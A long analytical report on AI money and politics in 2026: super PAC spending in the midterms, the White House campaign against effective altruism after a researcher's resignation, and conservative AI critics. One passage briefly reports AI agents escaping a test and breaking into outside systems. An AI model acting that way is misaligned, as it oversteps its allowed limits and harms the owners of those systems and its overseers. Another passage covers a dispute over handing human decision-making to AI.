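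The increase to $27 million is easier to explain. Adding Larsen's $3.3 million and about $600,000 from a smaller committee, Dream NYC, to Stan's $15 million gives $18.9 million, almost exactly the $19 million that Rogelberg gives for the pro-Bores side. The $21.3 million figure is the better measure of what the two networks spent against each other, and the $27 million figure of how much AI money voters were exposed to. Leading the Future spent about $2 million less than its backers had pledged, although Bores said on election night that it had spent over $10 million.

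### November

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the whole 2026 cycle, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). About a third of it went to New York's 12th District. Many headlines gave a figure of $250 million, which includes the cryptocurrency industry's $170.5 million. Most of the big losses in that total were crypto's, including the $64 million it spent trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate.

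The AI networks spent little on the races that decided control of Congress. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, less than a third of it in competitive contests. Public First had spent only $1.1 million on the general election, all of it in the previous few days. White's guide puts 72% of tech money in competitive races, but that figure includes crypto money and close primaries. Most of the AI networks' competitive spending was in primaries, especially the one in Manhattan.

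Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign money, thought the companies had underestimated how much the public hated data centres and feared for its jobs. Leading the Future didn't explain its choices to The Intercept. It may also have been following the plan it had borrowed from the crypto industry, of intimidating opponents in primaries and then rewarding likely winners. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) reported the admission on Townhall, a conservative site.

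The network spent heavily in only one competitive general election, in South Carolina, where Republican Senator Darline Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham. Other counts put the AI money supporting her at $4.1 million and $4.5 million, probably because they used different dates or committees. Andrews ran advertisements against "Data Center Darline" that presented her as the president's puppet, more interested in his data centre than in living costs, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). The AI money was consistent with this attack and may have strengthened it.

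Most of the Republicans whom either network had supported in the closest races also lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. The race-by-race account in White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, shows how this happened to both sides:

- In North Carolina's 1st District, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary. Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her, and she lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis.
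- In Alabama's 2nd District, Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques in the Republican primary. He lost to the Democrat Shomari Figures, even though the state had redrawn the district to favour Republicans.
- In Colorado's 8th District, Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. He lost to Manny Rutinel, whom Larsen's committee had helped in the Democratic primary.

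Colorado was a clear win for the safety side, though other AI groups probably didn't regard it as one.

### What win rates and a bad year can show

By early July, candidates supported by Leading the Future had won 25 of their 26 primaries, and those supported by Public First had won 10 of 11. Leading the Future had also opposed Bores, who lost.

Win rates like these mostly reflect which races a group enters. If a super PAC supports 80 candidates who are certain to win and 20 in even races, about 90 of them will win even if its money has no effect. A spokesman for the crypto network Fairshake gave its 2026 success rate as about 92%, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Money for a safe incumbent can still buy goodwill, which may be its purpose, but the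 result doesn't show whether voters liked the message.

In November, Republicans lost Senate seats in South Carolina, Texas and Kansas, where they would normally expect to win. Republican candidates were therefore likely to do badly whether or not they had AI money. It is a mistake to blame that money for all the losses, and for the same reason it is a mistake to credit Public First's $600,000 for the result in Colorado.

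Newsweek had rated every member of Congress on AI policy, and it found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost (87%) were AI "boosters", meaning that their votes and statements favoured rapid adoption. That figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also around 87%, boosters were no more likely to lose than other House Republicans.

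There were other causes too. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption", and data centres fitted both complaints because their builders got tax breaks while voters' electricity bills rose. Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, more than the AI super PACs' total of $79 million. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also says anger over data centres helped Democrats. Voters rejected the centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. These causes were not mainly about catastrophic risk or who funded AI safety.

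A fair test would compare similar Republicans in similar districts, some with AI money and some without, and adjust for how well each was polling beforehand. Even this would give only a rough answer, because so few competitive races had much AI money.

### Whose side is the money on?

By White's count, $50.2 million of the AI money helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. White appears to count attacks in a primary as help for that party's other candidates, so the Democratic total includes all of the roughly $27 million spent on the Manhattan race, even the money spent against Bores. Without that race, about $29 million helped Republicans and about $23 million helped Democrats.

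Public First's spending changes even more without Bores. In an earlier count, Citation Needed found that the network had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans. Bores accounted for $13.2 million of the Democratic money, and without him the network had spent nearly three times as much supporting Republicans as Democrats. Most of its spending against Republicans targeted one candidate, Daniel Franzese, in a Florida district where it was supporting another Republican, Scott Singer. Calling the network a Democratic committee would be inaccurate, although a critic could say that the one candidate it spent very heavily on was a Democrat.

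The messages were still partisan even though there was an arm for each party. While Think Big was attacking Bores for helping Trump's deportations, American Mission was praising Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior" and a "Trump conservative". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the Gober advertisement cost about $372,000 and never mentioned AI directly. Voters in each place saw a message for their own party and had little reason to learn about the other one. In Kansas, a conservative AI group called Alliance for a Better Future openly promoted AI while warning that politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". The group was helping Senator Roger Marshall, a Republican, who lost. The race drew only $81,000 of AI money, so his defeat is weak evidence about whether the argument works.

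Giving to both parties also exposed the networks to the charge that billionaires were buying the whole system, which Democrats and the left made most loudly. Bleeding the Future, a campaign by the organisers of a ChatGPT boycott, gathered more than 50 groups behind a pledge for politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future (LTF). The campaign openly tried to turn a donor's name into a source cue, saying there was no higher priority than "making LTF toxic". Part of the complaint in *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion article in the left-wing magazine In These Times, was that technology companies had funded both parties. The dislike of big donors went beyond AI. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) described losses for Elon Musk's preferred candidate in Texas and for the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson,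 who were running for office themselves.

The best available figure for this signal's effect comes from a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped that candidate. That share is too large to come from one party alone. But Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports AI regulation, commissioned the poll, and people are poor judges of how a single fact would change their vote. It is also easier to disapprove of a super PAC in a survey than to abandon one's own party's candidate over it. The question didn't separate money for regulation from money against it, so the result counts against Public First as much as its rival.

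A Democratic donor's name may widen the gap between the parties in support for AI safeguards, while a billionaire's name may lower support in both parties and leave the gap unchanged. For a bill that needs Republican votes in the Senate, the billionaire's name may be the smaller problem, because a senator from either party can vote for AI safeguards while denouncing the AI companies. Lasher combined the two positions in much the same way on the night he won.

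Supporting candidates of both parties may have done more for AI safety among legislators than among voters. Republicans such as Celeste Maloy of Utah and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won primaries in which Public First supported them, so they know that money is available to Republicans who favour safeguards. It will be easier to judge whether this changes any of their votes once the new Congress takes up an AI bill. Their opponents can also use the support against them by saying it came from Anthropic. Public First will have trouble showing whose money it was as long as the nonprofit keeps most of its donors secret.

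## The September 2026 campaign against effective altruism

Two months before the midterms, one resignation probably brought AI safety to more people than any super PAC's advertising did. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he was leaving Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The article put his audience at more than 100 million people overnight. *I Agree With Jacob* by paddo (2026) reports 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI received. The number of people was smaller, since one person can account for several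 views.

Some of Coxon's colleagues publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). According to paddo, the company's alignment lead also put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", though he planned to keep building.

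Coxon was hard to accuse of acting for money. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that he left two months before his shares would have vested. Anthropic went public that November. Critics instead looked into his associates and past beliefs.

### The search into Coxon's past

Conservative writers were already alleging left-wing effective altruist influence before Coxon resigned. In June, The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* had described Humans First, a campaign group with well-known conservative supporters, as a front for the "Effective Altruist (EA) left". Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon the day after the resignation and promised a bill to pause AI development, which gave these writers a politician to connect with Coxon. On 10 September the conservative site Townhall ran Bolt's *The Story Behind the Resignation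 of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), under a headline saying the story had become "a Lot More Complicated".

Five days later, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave a fuller version in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He called Coxon a "long-time AGI doomer" who had feared AI before joining either company (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can). According to Goertzel, Coxon chose his timing and had help from an effective altruist network skilled at handling the media.

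If Goertzel is right about Coxon's past, the popular story of a programmer who suddenly became frightened by his own work is wrong. That would make the resignation somewhat weaker evidence about what goes on inside the companies, because someone who already expects disaster may be alarmed by things that wouldn't worry a colleague. Coxon could still be sincere, and Goertzel himself thought his fears seemed heartfelt.

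There is some evidence of planning. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* reports that The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive on the resignation just before 8 p.m. Eastern time the same evening, so Coxon had presumably spoken to the newspaper beforehand. But people who resign in protest often speak to the press first, and doing so doesn't show that an organisation planned the resignation with him.

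### The Pentagon's post and the White House memo

The administration joined in within a week. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the country would stay "AI DOMINANT". The White House reposted it, and around the same time Trump wrote that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported on 15 September that top administration figures had made effective altruism a target that week. Two days later, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called their ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian", according to Forlini.

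The memo that named Dario and Daniela Amodei began circulating in the White House the following week. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, report that its author was a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House, and that he wrote it with Trump in mind. It blames effective altruism for building "the AI-doom pipeline" and says the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". It also discusses abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, and mentions Sam Bankman-Fried without tying him to any of these.

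Some of this has a basis in fact. Peter Singer, a philosopher closely associated with the movement's ideas, is a leading advocate of animal rights, and the movement's online forum has hosted an essay arguing that shrimp matter. Effective altruists also send a great deal of money abroad, and a voter can reasonably want that money spent at home. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) cites GiveWell's estimate of about 340,000 lives saved, mostly of young children in poor countries.

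The memo says that Amodei helped to build the movement and that the movement holds strange views, but it doesn't directly attribute those views to him. Its argument depends on readers making that connection themselves and extending it to his warnings about AI. Amodei has said he isn't an effective altruist, but it is hard for him to rebut the charge that he prefers shrimp to families because nobody has quite made it.

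The memo works even on people who have never heard of Dustin Moskovitz, unlike an attack on donors. A conservative reader already has opinions about veganism and abortion and can guess which party is associated with them.

A messenger's other beliefs are sometimes relevant. They can show poor judgement, which matters when the audience has to rely on that judgement. They can also affect how much someone would give up to reduce a risk, since a person who cares a lot about future generations will sacrifice more today. But the chance that an AI system escapes human control is a question of fact, not of values such as caring about shrimp. People also don't need unusual values to favor caution. A 10% chance of extinction this decade, if that estimate were right, would mean about 34 million expected deaths among Americans alive today. The memo's list of other beliefs doesn't help readers judge whether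 the estimate is right, which is the useful question.

The choice of target also suggests that the messenger mattered more than the message. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also called for slowing AI development that month. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates concentrated on Amodei because his politics and his focus on safety made him "an easy foil".

Others used the same method against METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), Foundation for Freedom Online objected that METR's chief executive had supported open borders, and compared AI safety experts to the people who had fought disinformation on social media, whom it regards as censors. Its questions about politics are better justified than the memo's, because it was responding to proposals to put outside evaluators inside AI companies,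 and people with that access should expect questions about their neutrality. But its evidence is uneven. It criticizes METR for working with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the federal government, and in September 2026 that government was run by Trump.

### Who spread the attack

The most detailed study of the backlash is Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), published in Model Republic by the Midas Project, an advocacy group that often criticises AI companies. With help from AI tools, Johnston searched X for keywords and collected more than 10,000 posts. He identified dozens of accounts that were promoting the attack and sorted their posts into nine themes, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", claims that AI safety is a "woke left" cause, and criticism of METR. All nine themes predated Coxon's resignation, and all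 rose sharply after it.

Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry or the White House. They included Leading the Future, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, the nonprofits Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, and *All-In*, a podcast that David Sacks co-hosts. Others, including the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, had no known industry ties. A few were on the left and dismissed fears about AI as industry hype.

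Johnston concluded that people close to the industry had pushed a concerted campaign. His data support only the narrower claim that such people were among the loudest critics. He chose the accounts because they were spreading the attack, so the study can't show what share of all criticism came from the industry. The timing doesn't establish that the critics coordinated either, because dozens of people who had never spoken to each other would also have posted more about AI safety in the week when so many people were reading about Coxon.

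Similar wording is slightly better evidence of coordination. In January, Johnston's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026) pointed to suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would block sales of advanced chips to China. But people on X often copy each other, so even very similar posts may not be coordinated.

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November, found more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money to promote mostly pro-industry articles on AI. Their shortened links led to the articles through a tracking address that contained a code for the influencer and the campaign. Many of the final addresses listed "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. Urban Legend is a marketing company that, according to an archived version of its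 terms, pays creators for results such as clicks. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of these links also posted an invitation to sign up with the company. Urban Legend declined to comment.

This evidence shows that the influencers probably had a common paymaster, but it mostly doesn't show who the clients were. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, the nonprofit linked to Leading the Future. Several campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, a senior policy adviser to Innovation Council Action. The evidence also doesn't show that anyone paid for the September attack in particular. The campaigns ran for more than a year, and many were about chip sales or "woke" AI.

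### Innovation Council Action

Innovation Council Action was supposed to be the main pro-Trump group on AI. It launched in March 2026 under Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, and promised to spend $100 million on the midterms. The White House was unhappy that Leading the Future also supported Democrats, and allies saw the new group as the solution, according to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*.

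The $100 million never became publicly visible. A linked PAC closed without raising or spending anything, and in June the group's YouTube video praising American AI companies had 15 views. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, still found no trace of election spending in early November. As a 501(c)(4), the group doesn't have to name its donors, and it doesn't have to report how much it has raised until it files its annual tax return. The money might have gone to work that leaves no public record, or it might never have existed.

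A filing in Utah lists three directors for the group. Mark Woolway is president of Craft Ventures, the investment firm that Sacks founded, and Brian Murray is its chief operating officer. The third, Chris Applegate, appears to be the consultant who manages Vice President JD Vance's relations with donors. Craft told Hashim that it isn't a donor and that its employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

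Innovation Council Action has repeated Sacks's warnings about regulatory capture, the charge he first made against Anthropic in 2025. In August it also sponsored an event with the conservative outlet Breitbart at which Emil Michael spoke, a month before he attacked effective altruism. These ties are about as close as the ones conservatives have found among AI safety groups, so a shared donor or a conference appearance is no better evidence of a plot by Sacks than of one by effective altruists.

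### Shared funding or coordination?

Two conservative investigations claimed that supposedly independent warnings about AI came from a single network. The first was Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026), which the Washington Examiner published on 17 September. Its subjects included the Tarbell Center, a nonprofit that offers fellowships to journalists who cover AI.

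Readers of the coverage should know about that kind of backing. The newsletter that traced Innovation Council Action's directors, for example, has published a disclosure about Coefficient Giving. But "allies" is a vague word, and accepting a grant doesn't necessarily mean taking instructions from the funder. To show that the money shaped the journalism, an investigator would need evidence that a funder had chosen the fellows, suggested stories or blocked stories. Comparing the fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same beat would also help, though reporters who apply for an AI fellowship may already be more worried about AI than their colleagues.

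The second investigation, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), appeared in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper. Wang alleged a "premeditated effort" to use three events to win support for a government-ordered slowdown. On 21 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had escaped a test and broken into outside systems. A week later, 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. The third event was Coxon's resignation in September.

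The letter itself credits two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, with organisational support. People therefore did coordinate the letter, and they said so. Wang then traces the two groups to effective altruism:

- Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the movement's forum since 2015 and spoke at one of its conferences in 2016. This is good evidence of a long association.
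- Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. But he worked there from 2024 to 2025, and FTX collapsed in 2022, so the grant says almost nothing about him.
- Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, gave money in April to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm of Public First. Wang connects this gift to Anthropic by calling the company Public First's primary funder. But Anthropic had given only a quarter of the money the group announced by the end of June, and had barred its use in federal elections.

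None of these links connects the letter to Coxon, or either of them to a common plan. Shared funders are especially weak evidence because Coefficient Giving supports so much of this field. Shared staff would be more informative, because one person in two organisations can carry plans between them. *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* (Wise, 2026), published five days before Coxon resigned, found that a strategist for the protest group Irreplaceable also works for the Center for AI Safety, which has effective altruist funding. Irreplaceable was offering $2,000 a week for work on what looked like a grassroots campaign. Messages, shared drafts or a common timetable would be much better proof of coordination than shared staff.

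The speed of the letter suggests some preparation, since gathering 1,300 signatures from rival companies within a week is difficult. The organisers may have had a draft ready for an incident like the one at Hugging Face. But they didn't cause the incident, and campaigners of every kind keep proposals ready for when people will listen.

Wang's account also covered two bipartisan bills. On 23 July the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The same day the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act, which he had worked on with the Democrat Lori Trahan. thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* describes the FRONTIER Act as a federal version of the California and New York safety laws. A Republican sponsor would normally reassure Republican voters, but Wang pointed out that Anthropic ranked first among Obernolte's campaign contributors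 and second among Lieu's. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates directly, so such totals come from employees and company PACs. Still, the example shows how a critic can present a Republican sponsor as further evidence of the network.

### Critics on the left

The administration's attack didn't make effective altruism popular with Trump's opponents. In October the left-wing *New Republic* published Gyauch-Lewis's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026), which mocked the Trump White House but argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement to justify hoarding wealth and building an oligarchy. A Democratic donor and technology entrepreneur told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous", and that their claims about AI safety were "bullshit". The donor had invested in an AI company, so business interests may have influenced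 these remarks as much as principle did.

The critics contradict each other. The memo criticizes effective altruists for caring too much about foreigners and animals, while the *New Republic* article presents their altruism as cover for the selfishness of the rich. But they agree that the movement belongs to an elite with little in common with ordinary people. A Democratic senator therefore can't assume that ties to effective altruism are harmless within her own party, even when Trump attacks them.

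The movement was slow to reply. Olvera, a supporter and former diplomat, wrote in October that much of the movement wasn't speaking up, and that many members, including some who work on AI safety, don't believe AI will kill everyone. By 9 November, the movement was trying to explain itself in response to accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

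### The accord and the argument over human control

On 29 September, five days after the memo became public, Anthropic and other leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Trump promoted the accord with a signed memorandum (Parks, 2026, *Trump administration misspells United States in AI memorandum*). The commitments are voluntary, but the White House has since given Anthropic and five other companies until the end of December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

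Outside auditors are similar to the outside evaluators that the Foundation for Freedom Online had attacked eight days before the signing. An opponent of regulation can consistently accept auditors whom companies agree to hire and reject evaluators whom the law would force on them. But the accord also suggests that Trump's side found some safety measures acceptable when Trump proposed them. It may have weakened the case for legislation by letting the White House say it had already acted. The attacks on effective altruism may have contributed to the stalemate in the Senate, but nobody involved has publicly given them as the reason.

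The memo's charge about "machine minds" resurfaced in another form in November. Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026), that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Axios also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and distinguished an AI that drives a car from one that governs a society. Axios stood by its report.

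This dispute was about what people at Anthropic believe about AI, so it was more relevant to safety than the arguments about shrimp were. It also gave the company's rivals a chance to set themselves apart. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, both spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge. They didn't name Anthropic or need to mention a political party.

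## Conservative critics of AI and the groups that work with them

In July 2025, the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill, with help from conservative Republicans. It was a rare defeat in Congress for the technology industry. The Republicans' arguments were mostly about children, jobs and the powers of the states. The White House memo of September 2026 nevertheless treated fear of AI as a product of the effective altruist left.

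### How the ban on state laws fell

Most critics noticed the ban only after the House had passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the ban, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former school counsellor, heard about the ban when her legislature had just passed a law to protect children from AI and adjourned for two years. She wrote an open letter asking the US Senate to remove the ban. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders. They praised the budget bill and Trump's vision of "American AI dominance", and objected only to losing the power to protect their citizens. A Republican senator could agree with their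 letter and still call himself loyal to Trump. Forty state attorneys general also opposed the ban, according to Inside Privacy.

In the Senate, Josh Hawley of Missouri was among the first to attack the proposed ban on state AI laws, and Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin also rebelled. Other senators had a financial reason to hesitate, because Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main advocate, had tied it to federal broadband grants. Axios (2025) reported that advocacy groups warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of the whole $42 billion programme, not just of the $500 million meant for AI.

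Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the ban early on, but just before the vote she agreed to a compromise with Cruz. The ban would last five years, and states could keep some laws, including certain protections for children online. Steve Bannon, a former Trump White House adviser, and his ally Mike Davis spent the next day attacking the deal on Bannon's podcast, *War Room*, as an "AI amnesty". Davis told The Verge that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. That is only about 90 contacts per senator if spread evenly, so private pressure may have mattered more. The two men offered to support Blackburn if she abandoned the deal, and they urged Trump's team to keep the president quiet about it.

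Blackburn gave up the compromise that night. She said the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. She and the Democrat Maria Cantwell then offered the amendment that removed the ban.

The result was less secure than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Republicans held 53 seats, and the amendment needed 51 votes if every senator voted. With all the Democrats in favour, it needed four Republicans, and it had five in Hawley, Paul, Johnson, Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine, who co-sponsored it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Woolf that everyone realised at about one in the morning that the ban didn't have the votes. Most Republicans, including Cruz, then joined the winning side, so their votes are poor evidence that they wanted states to regulate AI.

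Cruz blamed a long list of opponents, including China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. He left out the Republican governors and attorneys general. Effective altruists don't appear in Newser's account of the list either, so the "effective altruist" label may not yet have been much use with a Republican audience.

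### Reasons that owe nothing to effective altruism

The Republican dissenters' arguments did not rely on effective altruism. Greene called the ban "a violation of state rights". Paxton said she didn't want companies to "beta-test on our kids". Dissenters also warned of deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people) and lost jobs, according to The Markup (2025). Bannon's podcast has attacked AI companies for copyright theft and job destruction, Fortune (2026) reported.

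Some conservative critics also make a religious argument about human dignity. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that the main issue on the right was "man's place in the cosmos". On this view, God made people in his image, and nothing they build should supersede them. In May 2025, a group of Christian ministers urged the White House to be careful with AI. Joe Allen, who covered AI for *War Room* and wrote a book against transhumanism with a foreword by Bannon, counts the attempt to build something greater than the human mind among "the most blasphemous endeavors".

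Allen objects to superintelligence because he considers it blasphemous, while most AI safety researchers fear that it would escape human control. Many of the researchers would drop much of their opposition if someone proved that it would stay obedient, but Allen would not. He told Transformer, in *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, that he was never convinced AI would lead to collective ruin, though he found the warnings compelling enough to build a social movement on. The two camps can therefore support the same bill today and disagree later, for instance over whether a model that passes every safety test should be sold.

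Allen told Woolf that people look to politicians for "social proof" of what to think. Trump, he said, signals that technology leaders are the good guys, while Republicans such as Blackburn and Greene signal the opposite. He was describing competing source cues within one party. Woolf found the same split among Trump's supporters more widely, with investors such as Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel, along with Elon Musk, on one side and populists such as Bannon and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson on the other.

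### Signing with the other side

In October 2025, Bannon went beyond arguments about children and states' rights when he signed the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Other signers included the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The short text didn't commit signers to any view of why superintelligence was dangerous, so Bannon and Rice could agree to it for different reasons.

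A longer text, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, followed in March 2026. It has 34 principles on subjects such as human control, concentration of power and corporate accountability, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Bannon signed it alongside the American Federation of Teachers and the Progressive Democrats of America, as The Verge's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* reported. Eight months earlier, Cruz had blamed a teachers' union leader for his defeat.

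The Future of Life Institute was also behind this text. The Dossier, citing The Verge, reported that the institute's leader, Max Tegmark, invited Allen to a private meeting in Manhattan, and then to a January conference where about 90 political and civic leaders produced the declaration. The institute's role as organiser doesn't mean it originated the attendees' views, and The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears. Still, the institute's involvement made it easier for critics to connect Bannon with the funders of AI safety.

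### Conservatives under the White House attack

On 15 September 2026, the day Scribner reported that the administration had made effective altruism a target, Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute organised the event to press Congress to act faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote* (2026). Both men called for stronger oversight of AI, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, supported a pause on advanced AI the next day (Stan, *Hit the brakes*, 2026).

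Neither Bannon nor Hawley seems to have answered the attack on effective altruism directly, and both kept criticising AI companies for their own reasons. By early October, Hawley's "populist push" had exposed a split with Trump's hands-off approach, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026). Nicastro's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (2026), published in *The American Conservative* on 16 September, discussed the growing urgency of a political response to AI.

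The conservative critics' silence was probably sensible. A populist gains nothing by defending a movement that sends money abroad and worries about shrimp welfare, and Hawley can justify protecting children without it. But their silence also left the White House's description of AI safety mostly unchallenged among conservatives.

Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, reported that Humans First, a conservative-led group, published an "America First AI Policy" in mid-October that included both measures. Many effective altruists also support export controls on chips. But the visa restrictions made Humans First harder to mistake for a typical effective altruist organisation, because the White House memo had accused effective altruists of putting foreigners before citizens. Humans First may or may not have intended the proposal as a reply to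 the memo.

Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (23 September 2026) reports that other Republicans in Congress dismissed the AI companies' dire warnings as a money grab. They shared Hawley's distrust of the biggest AI companies, but took it as a reason to ignore the warnings rather than to regulate the companies, as he wanted.

### Who pays the groups

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a 501(c)(4) that calls itself bipartisan, voluntarily names its main supporters, who include Coefficient Giving, the Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and ARI's two founders. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave it one grant of $3 million over two years. ARI refuses money from companies and from outside the United States. Its president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman who also co-founded Public First, which does take money from an AI company, Anthropic.

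Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, has a clear conservative background. Woolf calls Beall's AI Policy Network bipartisan. Woolf's article quotes both men at length but doesn't name their funders, so a conservative reader would know who was speaking but not who funded them.

Opponents have focused most on money that reached Republican states. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) examined two nonprofits that promoted AI safety bills in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee. The founder of one, Encode AI, said in 2023 that most of its money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, whom the newspaper calls a liberal billionaire. By that standard, ARI also has a tie to the left. The second nonprofit the article examined, the Secure AI Project, doesn't disclose its donors, but its leader worked at Open Philanthropy for seven years.

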